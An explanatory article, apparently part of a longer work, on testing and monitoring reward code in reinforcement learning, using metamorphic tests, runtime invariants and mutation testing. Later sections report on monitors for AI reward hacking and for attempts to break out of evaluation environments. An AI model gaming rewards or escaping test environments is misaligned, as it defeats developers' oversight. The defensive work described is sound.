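For a verifier that grades mathematics, the natural relation is that equivalent forms of an answer should get the same score, so if 1/2 passes, 0.5 should too. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four verifier configurations this way, applying 43 kinds of rewriting, most of which preserve the meaning, to 4,990 reference answers. When a verifier rejects a rewritten answer that means the same, the rejection must be a false negative. Nobody has to judge the answer by hand, which made it easy to collect 307,420 verdicts.

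A verifier derived from the DeepSeek-Math project, which tidies answers and compares them as strings, rejected 25.4% of the answers that Xin had converted from fractions to decimals or vice versa. Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, rejected 19.1% of them when set to read plain expressions. Most failures came from formatting instead. In its default setting, Math-Verify accepted one half written in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics, but rejected the same answer followed by a period. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of its failures in that setting.

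Xin also tested rewrites that *do* change the meaning, such as adding 1 to the answer. Every verifier should reject these. One verifier allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is the error from adding 1 to 10,000. It rejected every answer that was too high by 1 when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more.

Tests like these need to treat crashes separately. If a verifier crashes on every wrong answer, a carelessly written script may record the crashes as rejections, so Xin counted them as missing verdicts. The tester also has to check what each verifier is meant to accept. If an exercise asks for a fraction, rejecting 0.5 may be correct, so Xin counted failures only for forms the verifier was supposed to handle.

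The percentages don't estimate how often training gives the wrong reward, because models add stray periods less often than Xin did, 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic, and Xin did not train any models. But a verifier is clearly faulty if adding a period changes its result, however often that happens.

### Data that the reward must ignore

Some specifications forbid the reward to depend on certain data, as with the chain of thought that Anthropic accidentally exposed to its reward code. The corresponding relation is simple. Let c be the chain of thought and x everything else in the episode, including the final answer. For any other chain of thought c′,

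R(x, c) = R(x, c′)

To run Redwood Research's proposed test on a large scale, the tester takes random episodes and edits only the recorded chain of thought in each. Asking the model to reason again instead would probably change the answer too, and the reward could then change for a legitimate reason.

The right edit depends on the grader. If a verifier searches the whole transcript for the right answer, removing the reasoning from an episode with a correct final answer might not change the reward. To expose this bug, the tester can insert the right answer into the reasoning of an episode whose final answer is wrong. The reward should stay at 0. For a grader that judges quality, replacing the reasoning with an admission of cheating is likely to have more effect than paraphrasing it. If the specification includes a length penalty, the replacement has to be as long as the original.

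Many graders are themselves language models and may give the same episode different scores on different occasions. Redwood Research suggests looking for changes larger than this random variation. One way to do so is to score each original episode twice and the altered version once. Suppose repeated scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a leak lets the altered reasoning shift the score by 0.3 points, up in some episodes and down in others. The average change could then be zero, since the rises and falls cancel. Squared differences don't cancel:

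```
original scored twice:      2 × 0.5²         =  0.50
original against altered:   2 × 0.5² + 0.3²  =  0.59
```

If the noise is normally distributed, this gap of 0.09 takes roughly 1,000 episodes to reach three standard errors. If only 8% of the episodes leak and the tester pools them all, the gap shrinks to about 0.007, and the test needs more than 100,000 episodes. Testing each environment separately avoids this dilution, and an edit that shifts the score more helps even further. A shift of 2 points raises the second figure to 4.5, which should be obvious after about ten episodes.

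A tester who can read the grader's input can use a simpler check that avoids the noise. The tester puts a random string of letters in the chain of thought and searches the input for it. This misses a leak in which another program summarizes the reasoning before it reaches the grader, so comparing scores is still useful.

### Relations that miss the bug

The Humanoid's contact cost was stuck at zero in version 4. Testing the relation "more force raises the cost, below the cap" would have caught the bug. A tester might well choose the weaker relation "more force never lowers the cost", which is also true of the specification, but this test would have missed the bug because a cost that is always zero passes it.

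The table compares these relations with a more exact one. The formula squares the forces, so doubling every force should quadruple the cost. The squared forces sum to 100,000 in the source test and 400,000 in the follow-up test, both well below the 20 million at which the cost is capped.

| Code | Cost before → after | "Never lowers" | "Raises" | "Quadruples" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.05 → 0.2 | pass | pass | pass |
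| stuck at zero | 0 → 0 | pass | **fail** | pass |
| clamp before weight | 0.000005 → 0.000005 | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| forces not squared | doubles | pass | pass | **fail** |
| weight ten times too large | 0.5 → 2 | pass | pass | pass |

The exact relation misses the cost stuck at zero, because four times zero is zero. None of the three relations catches the wrong weight, which can only be found by comparing the result with the specified number. A tester should therefore keep a worked example and use both of the last two relations. The limit on force also matters, because the "raises" relation would fail on correct code if both tests used forces above the cap.

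It also matters where the tester makes the change. The MuJoCo 2.0 simulator reported zero contact forces. If the tester passes invented forces directly to the cost function, the cost rises as it should and the test misses this fault. To find it, the tester has to change something physical, such as by dropping the robot from a greater height, and check that the harder landing gives a higher cost.

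AntMaze, whose code moved the goal before computing the reward, had a similar weakness. A test can detect rewards that are always zero by checking that arriving at the goal raises the reward, but checking only that getting closer to the goal never lowers the reward would miss them.

A flipped sign is a much larger error, yet it passes every symmetry test. If R(x) = R(y), then −R(x) = −R(y), so a reward with the wrong sign still stays the same when steps are mirrored, scenes are shifted, units are converted or the chain of thought changes. A reward that the code has doubled or cubed passes these tests too. A relation that specifies whether the reward should rise or fall catches the flip. With a flipped sign, doubling the torques changes the reward from −5.682 to −5.478, a rise where the specification requires a fall.

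One such relation may not be enough if the reward has several terms. In OpenAI's run, the reward model's score almost certainly had the wrong sign while the KL penalty had the right one. Checking that more drift never raises the reward would have missed the bug, but checking that a higher score raises the reward when drift stays the same would have caught it. A reasonable rule is to write at least one ordering relation for each term, with the other terms held fixed.

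Some evidence suggests that a small set of relations can be effective if they differ enough. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, asked university students to write relations for five small Java programs and used them to test copies with planted errors. They compared the results with random tests that detected only crashes and with random tests checked against a correct program. On average, three to six relations were enough to close 90% of the gap between these two baselines. Relations that concerned different aspects of a program found more errors than the same number chosen at random.

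The result may be too optimistic for rewards, because these programs did things like multiplying matrices. An error in a matrix product usually breaks some algebraic rule, but a wrong weight in a reward often breaks none, as the last row of the table shows.

### Tests of trained policies

Most published work that combines metamorphic testing with reinforcement learning tests the trained policy rather than the reward. Gross and colleagues tested a policy on Cart Pole, where it balances a pole on a moving cart. Their relation was that a policy that succeeds from a difficult starting position should also succeed from an easier one, with the pole closer to upright. They found over 100 cases in which the policy kept the pole up from the harder start but failed from the easier one.

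Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* to separate a policy's mistakes from failures that no policy could have avoided. One test uses a simulated car on a two-lane highway. If the policy gets through heavy traffic but crashes after the tester removes another car, the crash was avoidable. Because traffic appears at random, they estimated the crash risk from 50 runs per state. The test found 553.2 faulty states on average, compared with 588.7 for a perfect oracle, which they could compute only because the game is small. In a moon-landing game, at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash would have greatly overstated the policy's mistakes.

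Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, used symmetry instead. They extracted simple rules from trained Pac-Man policies, such as not going north into a wall when there is no food that way, and rotated them to cover the other directions. They counted it as a weakness in the policy if forcing it to obey the rotated rules significantly raised its average return. Across six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, 5 to 16% of the rule sets revealed a weakness. Randomly generated rules did better in three of the driving tasks, so the symmetries there may have been poorly chosen.

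Source and follow-up tests also work for reward code, which is easier to test in most respects. A policy that limps slightly to the left may just have learned imperfectly, but a reward formula that treats both sides alike must give mirrored states the same reward, apart from rounding. One call to a reward function also takes far less time than 50 simulated drives. A shift of 100 meters tests reward code better than a shift of a millimeter, whose effect could disappear within the rounding tolerance. Eniser and colleagues advise making only small changes because a policy that succeeds in one state rarely fails in a much easier one, but this advice doesn't apply to reward code.

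Testing the policy is a poor substitute for testing the reward. Tappler and colleagues use the return to decide whether a rule helped, so if the reward had the wrong sign, they would count harmful rules as improvements. Eniser and colleagues avoid this problem because they look for crashes, regardless of the reward. But a crash in light traffic doesn't show whether the reward, the training algorithm or a lack of practice was to blame.

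Direct metamorphic tests of reward functions are rare. Xin's study of verifiers seems to be the only published one that tests reward *code* this way. *reWordBench* (2025) runs similar tests on learned reward models, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) notes that *reWordBench* found large drops in accuracy after minor edits to the text. The remedy for a learned model is more training, because it has no faulty line to correct. There seems to be no published study that tests the reward functions of simulated robots this way, even though checking most of the relations described here would take only a few lines of code.

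## Which invariants can be checked while training runs?

Tests on generated inputs end before training starts and cover only the states that a tester produced. An invariant is a condition that must hold at every step or episode of a running program, so checking one during training covers the states the policy reaches. For example, testing the Humanoid's healthy bonus beforehand requires a special generator of fallen robots. Checking it during training doesn't, because an untrained Humanoid falls in almost every episode. However, the policy has already collected at least one wrong reward by the time a check fails.

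Programmers have long put such conditions into their code as assertions, which stop the program when a condition is false. In the 1980s, Bertrand Meyer built the idea into the programming language Eiffel and called it "design by contract". A contract states what must be true before a routine runs and what will be true afterward. For the Humanoid's reward function, a contract could require that positions and forces be finite and guarantee that the healthy bonus is exactly 0 or 5.

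Someone has to think of each hand-written invariant. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues began developing in the late 1990s, records a program's values as it runs and lists conditions that held throughout. Given logs from version 4 of the Humanoid, a tool of this kind would report that the contact cost always equals 0. The code does behave that way, but the behavior violates the specification, so the report helps only if a person reads it and recognizes the bug. If someone turned the whole list into assertions, the program would stop as soon as a maintainer fixed the bug.

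### At every step

The most basic check is that the reward is a finite number. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for results such as infinity minus infinity, and any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN. *Dealing with NaNs and infs*, a guide from the training-algorithm library Stable-Baselines3, shows that Python's NumPy package lets NaNs spread silently even when it is set to raise an error for every invalid operation.

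Other checks can also miss NaNs. Any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that stops training if the reward is above 30 misses a NaN, while one that stops training *unless* the reward is between −30 and 30 catches it. Capping a value can also hide a NaN. In plain Python, `min(10, x)` returns 10 when x is NaN, so a NaN force would turn into the maximum contact cost.

The Humanoid's specification implies bounds for most of its reward terms. The healthy bonus is 0 or 5, and the contact cost is between 0 and 10. Each of the 17 joint commands is at most 0.4 in magnitude, so the control cost can't exceed 0.1 × 17 × 0.4², or 0.272. When the log omitted the weight of 0.1, it would have shown 0.68 for the worked step, well over the limit. Forward speed has no declared bound, but 20 meters per second is faster than any human sprinter. If the code doesn't subtract the step's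 starting position, the reported speed reaches that value once the robot is 0.3 meters from the origin, which should happen early in training.

Inputs should also be current. According to the Farama Foundation, the positions logged for some of the older robots lagged one simulator step behind. For a robot walking at 1 meter per second, a lag of 0.003 seconds causes an error of 3 millimeters, so a comparison with the current position needs a tolerance smaller than that to catch it. A more general method is to label every input with its step and check that the labels match.

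The AntMaze code moved the goal before computing the reward. Such a check would compare the goal used for the reward with the one the Ant was pursuing when it acted. It would fail the first time an Ant reached the goal, but that could take days of training, so placing the Ant at the goal by hand is still the better test.

### At the end of an episode

Version 5 of the robot environments logs every reward term, so a program can add up the terms over an episode and compare the total with the return that the training algorithm received. The comparison covers both the reward function and the code between the environment and the algorithm. If a wrapper rescales the rewards on purpose, the comparison has to use the unscaled rewards, and the wrapper needs its own check.

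An equally easy check is to count the healthy bonuses, which should equal the number of steps that ended with the torso between 1.0 and 2.0. Before version 5, a robot that fell on its 20th step received 20 bonuses instead of 19, so this check would have failed in the first episode that ended in a fall.

A reward for finishing should arrive exactly once in a successful episode and never in any other. Suppose the spaceship's landing bonus is 100 and a programmer forgets to end the episode at touchdown. The ship can then sit on the ground and collect 100 at every step. If the code instead resets the environment before recording the last reward, the bonus is lost.

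Potential-based shaping terms have a neat invariant of their own. Their discounted sum over T steps must equal γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Here is an invented episode of three steps that ends in a final state with potential 0:

```
potentials:      2 → 5 → 4 → 0,  with γ = 0.9
shaping terms:   2.5,  −1.4,  −4
discounted sum:  2.5 − 0.9×1.4 − 0.81×4  =  −2
expected:        0.9³×0 − 2              =  −2
```

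If the programmer leaves γ out of the shaping term, the terms become 3, −1 and −4, and their discounted sum is −1.14. The check can safely take the potentials from the code under test, because any potentials leave the best policy unchanged, but it needs a second check that every true final state has potential 0. An episode that ends only because it reached a time limit may stop at any potential.

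### Over a whole run

Some faults can't be detected from a single step. For example, a contact cost of 0 is normal while a robot is in mid-air and suspicious only if it never changes. A check for this can record the minimum and maximum of every reward term and every observation, and raise an alert if the two are still equal after 10,000 steps.

Under MuJoCo 2.0, that alarm would have gone off for the 84 contact-force entries in the Ant's observation and for the contact cost in its reward, probably within minutes of starting the first training run, without anyone having to know the correct force. It would also have caught the version 4 contact cost and the old healthy bonus, which was 5 at every step, even when the robot fell.

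However, false alarms are easy to produce. A Humanoid that has learned not to fall earns a bonus of 5 at every step, as it should, so an alarm that checks only recent steps will go off once training succeeds. Other terms are constant on purpose. For example, the Farama Foundation advises people who load a new robot model to set the control cost weight to 0 at first. The alarm should therefore cover the whole run and skip terms that the team has declared constant.

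Rare rewards are harder to check. If an untrained Ant reaches its goal once in 10,000 episodes on average, a correct reward has a 90% chance of staying at 0 for the first 1,000. A better alarm is tied to the event that should change the reward, and goes off if the Ant has stood on the goal but the reward has never been above 0.

A related check looks for a term that is much larger than the others, though how much a term varies between episodes is more informative than its size. In the worked step, the healthy bonus makes up 73% of the four terms' combined absolute value, so an alarm set at 70% would go off on correct code. But the bonus is the same at every upright step, so it doesn't affect the choice between two ways of walking. The check can also catch negligible terms, such as a contact cost that could never exceed 0.000005.

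The most valuable check of a whole run is probably to compare the reward with a separately coded measure of success, such as distance walked. If the reward rises while the success measure falls, something is wrong. When the sign of their reward flipped, Ziegler and colleagues had a suitable measure, a classifier they had trained on product reviews to recognize positive sentiment for another experiment in the same paper. Running it on a sample of outputs every few minutes would have shown the text becoming more negative as the reward rose. This check can also catch specification flaws. In CoastRunners, the boat's score would have kept climbing while the number of finished races stayed at zero.

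*Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that runs many such checks automatically. For example, it warns if the spread of rewards stagnates early in training, if the agent gets stuck at a low reward, or if random actions easily reach the maximum. It diagnosed 10 of 12 real faults from Stack Overflow posts and lengthened the runs by 16% on average. In a separate study with 15 practitioners, those who used the tool found 3.6 times as many faults as those who debugged by hand.

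These results are weak evidence about reward functions, because most of the 12 faults were in the training algorithm, such as too little exploration. RLExplorer missed the fault closest to a reward bug, a wrong calculation of the discounted reward. Bouchoucha and colleagues explain that the tool doesn't check this calculation because many formulas for it are valid. RLExplorer did warn that the final rewards were far below the maximum, which might have led a developer to investigate.

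### Episodes with a known order

A team can also keep a few recorded episodes whose ranking is undisputed and rescore them whenever the code, the weights or the simulator changes, even mid-run. The table shows this check for three Humanoid episodes. In the first, the Humanoid repeats the worked step 1,000 times. In the second, it stands still at negligible cost. In the third, it repeats the worked step 20 times and then falls, which ends the episode.

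| Reward code | Walks | Stands | Falls | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 5,682 | 5,000 | 114 | right |
| sign flipped | −5,682 | −5,000 | −114 | **reversed** |
| 6 subtracted at every step | −318 | −1,000 | −6 | **wrong** |
| contact cost stuck at zero | 6,182 | 5,000 | 124 | right |

The ranking catches the two errors that would ruin training but misses the milder one, a contact cost stuck at zero. Catching it takes a pair of walkers with the same speed but different contact forces. If the contact cost is stuck at zero, both walkers get the same return, and the check treats a tie as a failure. Each term needs its own pair, just as each needs its own metamorphic relation. It is also best to replay the recorded actions in the simulator rather than reuse stored contact forces, which would hide a simulator that has started to report zeros.

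*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) was an early application of this idea. It proposed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to published papers on self-driving cars. For nine of the reward functions, it could estimate the returns of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the car that crashed the higher return. These were most likely specification flaws, though a bug in the code could produce the same ranking.

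Another of the eight checks concerns risk. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. That order is right. But if c is the chance of a crash, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10(1 − c) − 50c = 0

which gives c = 1/6. The reward therefore favors driving even if the car crashes on every seventh trip. The two rewards that had passed the test with the parked car ran into problems on this one.

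Muslimani and colleagues also turned ranking into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the person's ranking. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. In the driving example, a gamble with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, which a sensible person would not do. Adding the safe trip and the certain crash makes six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

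Multiplying the reward by a positive number never changes the score. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it either if episodes are infinite and the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. Both changes are known to be harmless, and under these conditions neither causes a false alarm.

The individual pairs are more useful than the score for finding bugs. If a team ranks a soft walker, a hard walker, a standing robot and a falling one, a contact cost stuck at zero ties the soft and hard walkers, which is one pair out of six. The score is still high, at 5/√(6 × 5), or 0.91.

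Two small studies suggest that the score helps people choose rewards. In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time without the score and 93% with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another group of 11 tuned eight reward weights for a lunar lander. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score and 20% if not. The two groups had only six and five people, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Both studies were about choosing weights, and neither included deliberately planted coding errors.

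### What the standard checkers leave out

Reinforcement learning libraries include programs that check a new environment, but an environment can pass and still have bugs. Gymnasium's `check_env` tests the declared ranges of actions and observations, the types of the returned values, and whether the same seed and action give the same reward twice. The last test can catch a reward bug, such as one caused by a stored position that the environment fails to clear between episodes.

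The checker also makes sure that each step returns a new observation instead of overwriting the old one. If an environment reuses the same array, the previous observation saved by the reward code changes along with the new one, and every speed calculated from the difference between them is zero.

Stable-Baselines3's `env_checker` checks for NaNs and infinite values over ten random steps, which is 0.15 seconds of simulated time in Humanoid. For tasks with a goal, it also takes one random action after a reset and checks that the reward matches the output of the environment's `compute_reward` function. In AntMaze, that action would almost certainly leave the Ant short of the goal, so both values would be zero with or without the bug.

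Neither program has information about what the reward should be. A reward with a flipped sign is still a finite, repeatable number of the right type, so it passes both programs' checks.

### Warn, drop or stop

A check also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. The VecCheckNan wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 checks for NaNs and infinite values throughout training. The source code for vec_check_nan shows that, by default, the wrapper prints one warning and then stops checking. It is easy to miss one warning in an overnight run's log. A programmer can set the wrapper to raise an error instead, which seems better for a condition that correct code never violates.

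Dropping the affected episodes can distort training. With the old healthy bonus, the faulty episodes were exactly those in which the robot fell, so dropping them would have removed all the agent's experience of falling. Dropping episodes is safer when the fault is unrelated to the agent's behavior, as when the simulator crashes. For language models, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared dropping flagged outputs with penalizing them and concluded that monitoring is no substitute for careful environment design.

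An alarm that is often false, such as the one for constant terms, should pause the run rather than end it automatically. Suppose one alarm in ten is real, an engineer needs an hour to investigate, and 20 hours of training remain. Ignoring the alarm wastes two hours on average, so a one-hour pause is worthwhile. If the run's state is saved first, training can resume where it stopped, and a false alarm delays it by only about an hour.

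People can also report problems during training, for example with the stop cord that Ziegler and colleagues proposed for labelers. The labelers were well placed to use one because their written instructions independently stated part of the specification. In one version of the set-up, training already paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule, so a stop cord would have needed little extra machinery.

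A labeler might stop training for no good reason. Labelers agreed with the researchers only 38% of the time when picking the most positive of four texts, compared with 25% for guessing. But it is much easier to recognize a model that answers every innocent passage with explicit text. Requiring two or three labelers to call for a stop would probably prevent most false stops.

Developers have begun to combine these responses. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors evaluations, not training, for attempts to break out of the test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. According to *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on LessWrong, the company has also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what the training was teaching its models.

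### Screening and monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic's April 2026 account of Claude Mythos Preview is the most detailed public description of such checks on a frontier model. Before training, the company screened its environments for exploitable rewards and for mismatches between what a prompt requests and what gets rewarded. It found and fixed numerous problems but did not measure what share of all problems the screening caught. The model trained on some faulty environments that the screening missed.

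During training, a monitoring system examined the episodes. Anthropic tested one key component of this system on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would have treated them as a severe issue. Some of the hacks it missed were hard to distinguish from ordinary incomplete or inefficient work.

The 90% figure refers to kinds of hack, not episodes. A hack that earns reward will recur, so the monitor doesn't have to catch it every time. If a hack appears in 1,000 episodes and the monitor flags only 5% of them, the team can still expect about 50 flags. But Anthropic chose the hacks for the test, and nobody knows how well the result carries over to hacks that nobody has thought of. A monitor that reads episodes is also unlikely to detect a bug that leaves them looking normal, and the error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward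 code may well have been such a bug.

When monitoring detects a hack, Anthropic's stated policy is to find and fix the cause, such as an incorrect reward signal or a flaw in the environment. It does not use the monitor's output as a reward or penalty. Doing so would make the monitor and its errors part of the reward function, so the monitor could no longer check that function independently.

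## How does mutation testing show whether the tests are good enough?

Passing tests are reassuring only if the same tests would have failed on faulty code. Mutation testing checks this by breaking the code on purpose. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward made the early case for it in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978). A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small error, such as a plus in place of a minus. The tester runs the tests on every mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests have killed the mutant, and if they all pass, it has survived.

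Some mutants behave exactly like the original. For example, the Humanoid's control cost can never exceed 0.272, so a mutant that caps it at 1 gives the right reward for every valid input. No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so it doesn't count:

mutation score = mutants killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

No algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant, so people often have to judge the survivors by hand.

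### Six mutants of the Humanoid's reward

Suppose a tester has two tests for the Humanoid. The contact test requires the contact cost to rise when the robot lands harder, and the bonus test requires that fallen robots get no healthy bonus. Both pass on the correct code. The tester makes the six mutants below and later adds two more tests, shown in the last two columns. A dash means the test passes and so misses the error.

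| Mutant | Contact test | Bonus test | Torque test | Worked step (5.682) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| control cost added, not subtracted | – | – | kills | kills (5.818) |
| contact cost set to 0 | kills | – | – | kills (6.182) |
| bonus paid without a health check | – | kills | – | – |
| heights of exactly 1.0 and 2.0 no longer healthy | – | – | – | – |
| forward weight 12.5 instead of 1.25 | – | – | – | kills (16.932) |
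| whole reward doubled | – | – | – | kills (11.364) |

The first two tests kill one mutant each. The last mutant doubles the reward, which changes every output, so it is not strictly equivalent to the original. But doubling leaves the best policy unchanged, and the tester is looking for errors that would mislead training, so it makes sense to exclude this mutant, which gives a score of 2/5, or 40%.

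Keeping the doubled reward in the count would have made the score 2/6, or 33%. The choice of which mutants to count can change the score considerably. In Canedo's air traffic simulator, one set of property tests scored 26% when mutants in code the tests never ran counted as survivors, and 41% when those mutants were excluded.

The tests so far miss the control cost with the wrong sign, which is an obvious gap. Adding the torque test, which requires that larger joint commands lower the reward when all else stays equal, kills this mutant and raises the score to 3/5.

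One of them multiplies the forward weight by 10. None of the three tests compares the code with a specified number, so any positive weight would pass. This error could easily change how the robot moves. Compare a robot that walks at 1 meter per second for all 1,000 steps with one that runs at 2 meters per second and falls after 600. Ignoring the two costs, the returns are:

```
                    walks 1,000 steps    runs 600 steps, then falls
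weight 1.25:        1,000 × 6.25 =  6,250     600 × 7.5 =  4,500
weight 12.5:        1,000 × 17.5 = 17,500     600 × 30  = 18,000
```

With the wrong weight, running until it falls becomes the better policy. Adding the worked step as a test kills this mutant and raises the mutation score to 4/5.

The other survivor excludes the end points of the healthy range, which the specification here includes. A simulated torso will almost never be at a height of exactly 1.0, so this mutant is harmless. But it reveals a more serious gap, because none of the three property tests requires the code to give the bonus. A lower limit of 1.3 instead of 1.0 would pass all three, and would also pass the worked step if the torso there is at 1.4. Adding two examples that expect a bonus at heights of exactly 1.0 and 2.0 would kill the survivor and catch the wrong limit.

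The bonus mutant checks the input generator as well as the test. If the generator produces only upright robots, the bonus test passes on the mutant, so the tester learns that something is missing even though the test looks fine.

Mutation testing takes the unmodified code as the standard. Suppose someone had written the worked-step test for version 4 of the Humanoid by running the code and copying its output, 6.182. That test would kill the mutants with the wrong control cost and the wrong forward weight, and its score would look respectable, but it would also fail on the corrected code. A mutation score measures how well the tests detect changes to the code's current behavior, which is only useful if the code is right or the expected values come from a source other than the code.

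For the same reason, all the tests must pass before mutation testing starts. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, point out that this requirement excludes the tests that expose an existing bug. On version 4, the contact test fails immediately. A tester who deleted it to meet the requirement would lose the most useful result.

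### Why small errors might stand in for real ones

Real bugs can be more complicated than a swapped sign, so using small artificial errors to judge tests relies on two assumptions.

One assumption behind mutation testing, from Budd, DeMillo and colleagues' *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, is that a competent programmer who understands the task writes a program that is either correct or "close" to correct. Many documented reward bugs fit this assumption. In AntMaze, two operations were in the wrong order, and the reward code for OpenAI's language model had a sign error. Specification flaws don't fit. For example, no small edit to the CoastRunners score would have made it reward finishing the race.

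The other assumption is the coupling effect. DeMillo and colleagues state that tests that uncover simple errors are often effective at uncovering much more complex ones. If so, a tester can plant errors one at a time and expect the tests that catch them to catch combinations too.

OpenAI's bug shows where mutation testing can fail. In the reconstruction given earlier, the bug combined two sign errors, one in the whole reward and one in the KL penalty. A test suite for this reward might include one test that more drift lowers the reward and another that a higher score raises it.

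| Error | Reward computed | Drift test | Score test |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole reward negated | −r + b·log(π/p) | kills | kills |
| penalty sign flipped | r + b·log(π/p) | kills | – |
| both together | −r − b·log(π/p) | – | kills |

A tester with only the drift test would kill both single errors and get a perfect score on them, but would miss the combination that actually happened, because the second error hides the first from that test. With both tests, the coupling effect holds again. It is probably worth checking that each mutant is killed for the right reason, and being suspicious when one test kills them all.

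### Killed by a test or by training

In the examples so far, a mutant is killed when a test of the reward code fails. Reinforcement learning researchers usually train agents on the mutated program instead, and call the mutant killed if those agents behave measurably differently from normal ones.

Running a few tests on six mutants of a short reward function should take seconds or minutes, whereas training 20 agents on each mutant and 20 on the original takes 140 runs. At the 6 to 25 hours per run that the AGILE engineers report for their humanoid robots, those runs would take 840 to 3,500 hours on one graphics processor.

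Randomness is also a bigger problem with training. A reward function normally gives the same output for the same input, so a single failed test is conclusive. But two agents trained on the same correct reward can differ widely in ability just because their random seeds differed, so one bad agent is weak evidence that the reward is wrong. As with the Ants trained with and without contact forces, both groups also have to be scored with the same reward.

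Tests of the code can kill a mutant that training would not, and the reverse. A test at a height of exactly 1.0 kills the mutant with the narrower healthy range, though training on it would almost certainly produce robots that behave the same. The mutant with a forward weight of 12.5 survived all three property tests, but it would probably change how the robots run. Training is therefore the way to find out which bugs matter, but running the tests on the mutants is more relevant for judging whether the reward tests are good enough, because it shows which bugs a team would notice in time.

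### Mutants of the training program

Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults*, built a tool called RLMutation, with 11 kinds of mutation drawn partly from existing lists of faults, including the one by Nikanjam and colleagues. They fall into three groups:

- **Environment:** add noise to the reward, repeat the previous observation and reward, or return a next state and reward that don't belong to the action taken (in two variants).
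- **Agent:** omit the discount factor, process rewards in the wrong order, fail to update the state, lose the final state of an episode, or use the wrong loss function.
- **Policy:** change the neural network's activation function or the optimizer that trains it.

They trained 20 agents for each combination of mutation, task and algorithm. The tasks were Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and the algorithms were PPO, A2C and DQN, which are all standard choices. A "test" here is an environment in which the trained agents perform.

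Much of the paper is about when to count a mutant as killed. An older rule compares agents in pairs, and Tambon and colleagues adapted it so that a mutant is killed if its agent earns less than 90% of the normal agent's reward in at least 80% of the pairs. Another rule applies a statistical test to the two groups' rewards and requires the difference to be both significant and reasonably large. Under their own rule, a mutant is killed if normal and mutated agents differ more from each other than normal agents differ among themselves. Of the 68 combinations they tried in the standard environments, the pairwise rule killed 44, the statistical test 49 and their own rule 57. All three rules were applied to the same agents, so a fair part of any such score depends on how "killed" is defined.

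Reward noise was the hardest mutation to detect. In six combinations of task and algorithm, the pairwise rule detected it in none, the statistical test in one and the new rule in two. This agrees with the evidence that random errors often only slow learning down. Variation among normal agents may also have made the noise harder to detect. With DQN, normal agents averaged 155 points on Lunar Lander with a standard deviation of 84, which could hide a sizable effect.

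Other mutations were too easy to detect. Under the statistical test, six of them, including the wrong loss function and the missing state update, were detected in every environment the researchers generated by changing properties such as gravity or the mass of the cart. A mutation that every test detects doesn't help distinguish a good set of tests from a bad one. The researchers therefore combined the more subtle mutations into pairs. Under their own rule, 16 of the 23 pairs were harder to detect than their parts, meaning fewer environments revealed the pair than revealed at least one of the two errors alone. This is some evidence against relying too heavily on the coupling effect, though it comes from only a handful of environments.

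In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) derived 15 kinds of mutation from a larger collection of 2,787 posts about faults, and implemented 8 of them. On tasks including the Humanoid, they paired each of 10 normal agents with a mutated agent trained from the same random seed and counted how often each succeeded. They then applied Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the two agents were equally good. In an invented case with 50 attempts each, 45 successes for the normal agent against 35 for the mutant gives p = 0.023, which kills the mutant. If the mutant succeeds 38 times instead, p is 0.11 and it survives. A mutation counts as killed overall only if at least half of the pairs show a significant difference, leaving out pairs in which the mutated agent did better.

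They also discarded mutants that were no different from the original even on the training episodes, and mutants that failed over 90% of the episodes the original passed. They then checked whether a set of test episodes chosen to be difficult killed more of the remaining mutants than an easy set did. On the Humanoid trained with the SAC algorithm, the easy set killed none of the mutants and the difficult set killed 17%. Thomas and colleagues count this as perfect sensitivity, because their measure divides the gap between the two scores by the higher one. But the difficult set still missed five mutants in six. With another algorithm, TQC, the easy set killed 5% and the difficult set 10%.

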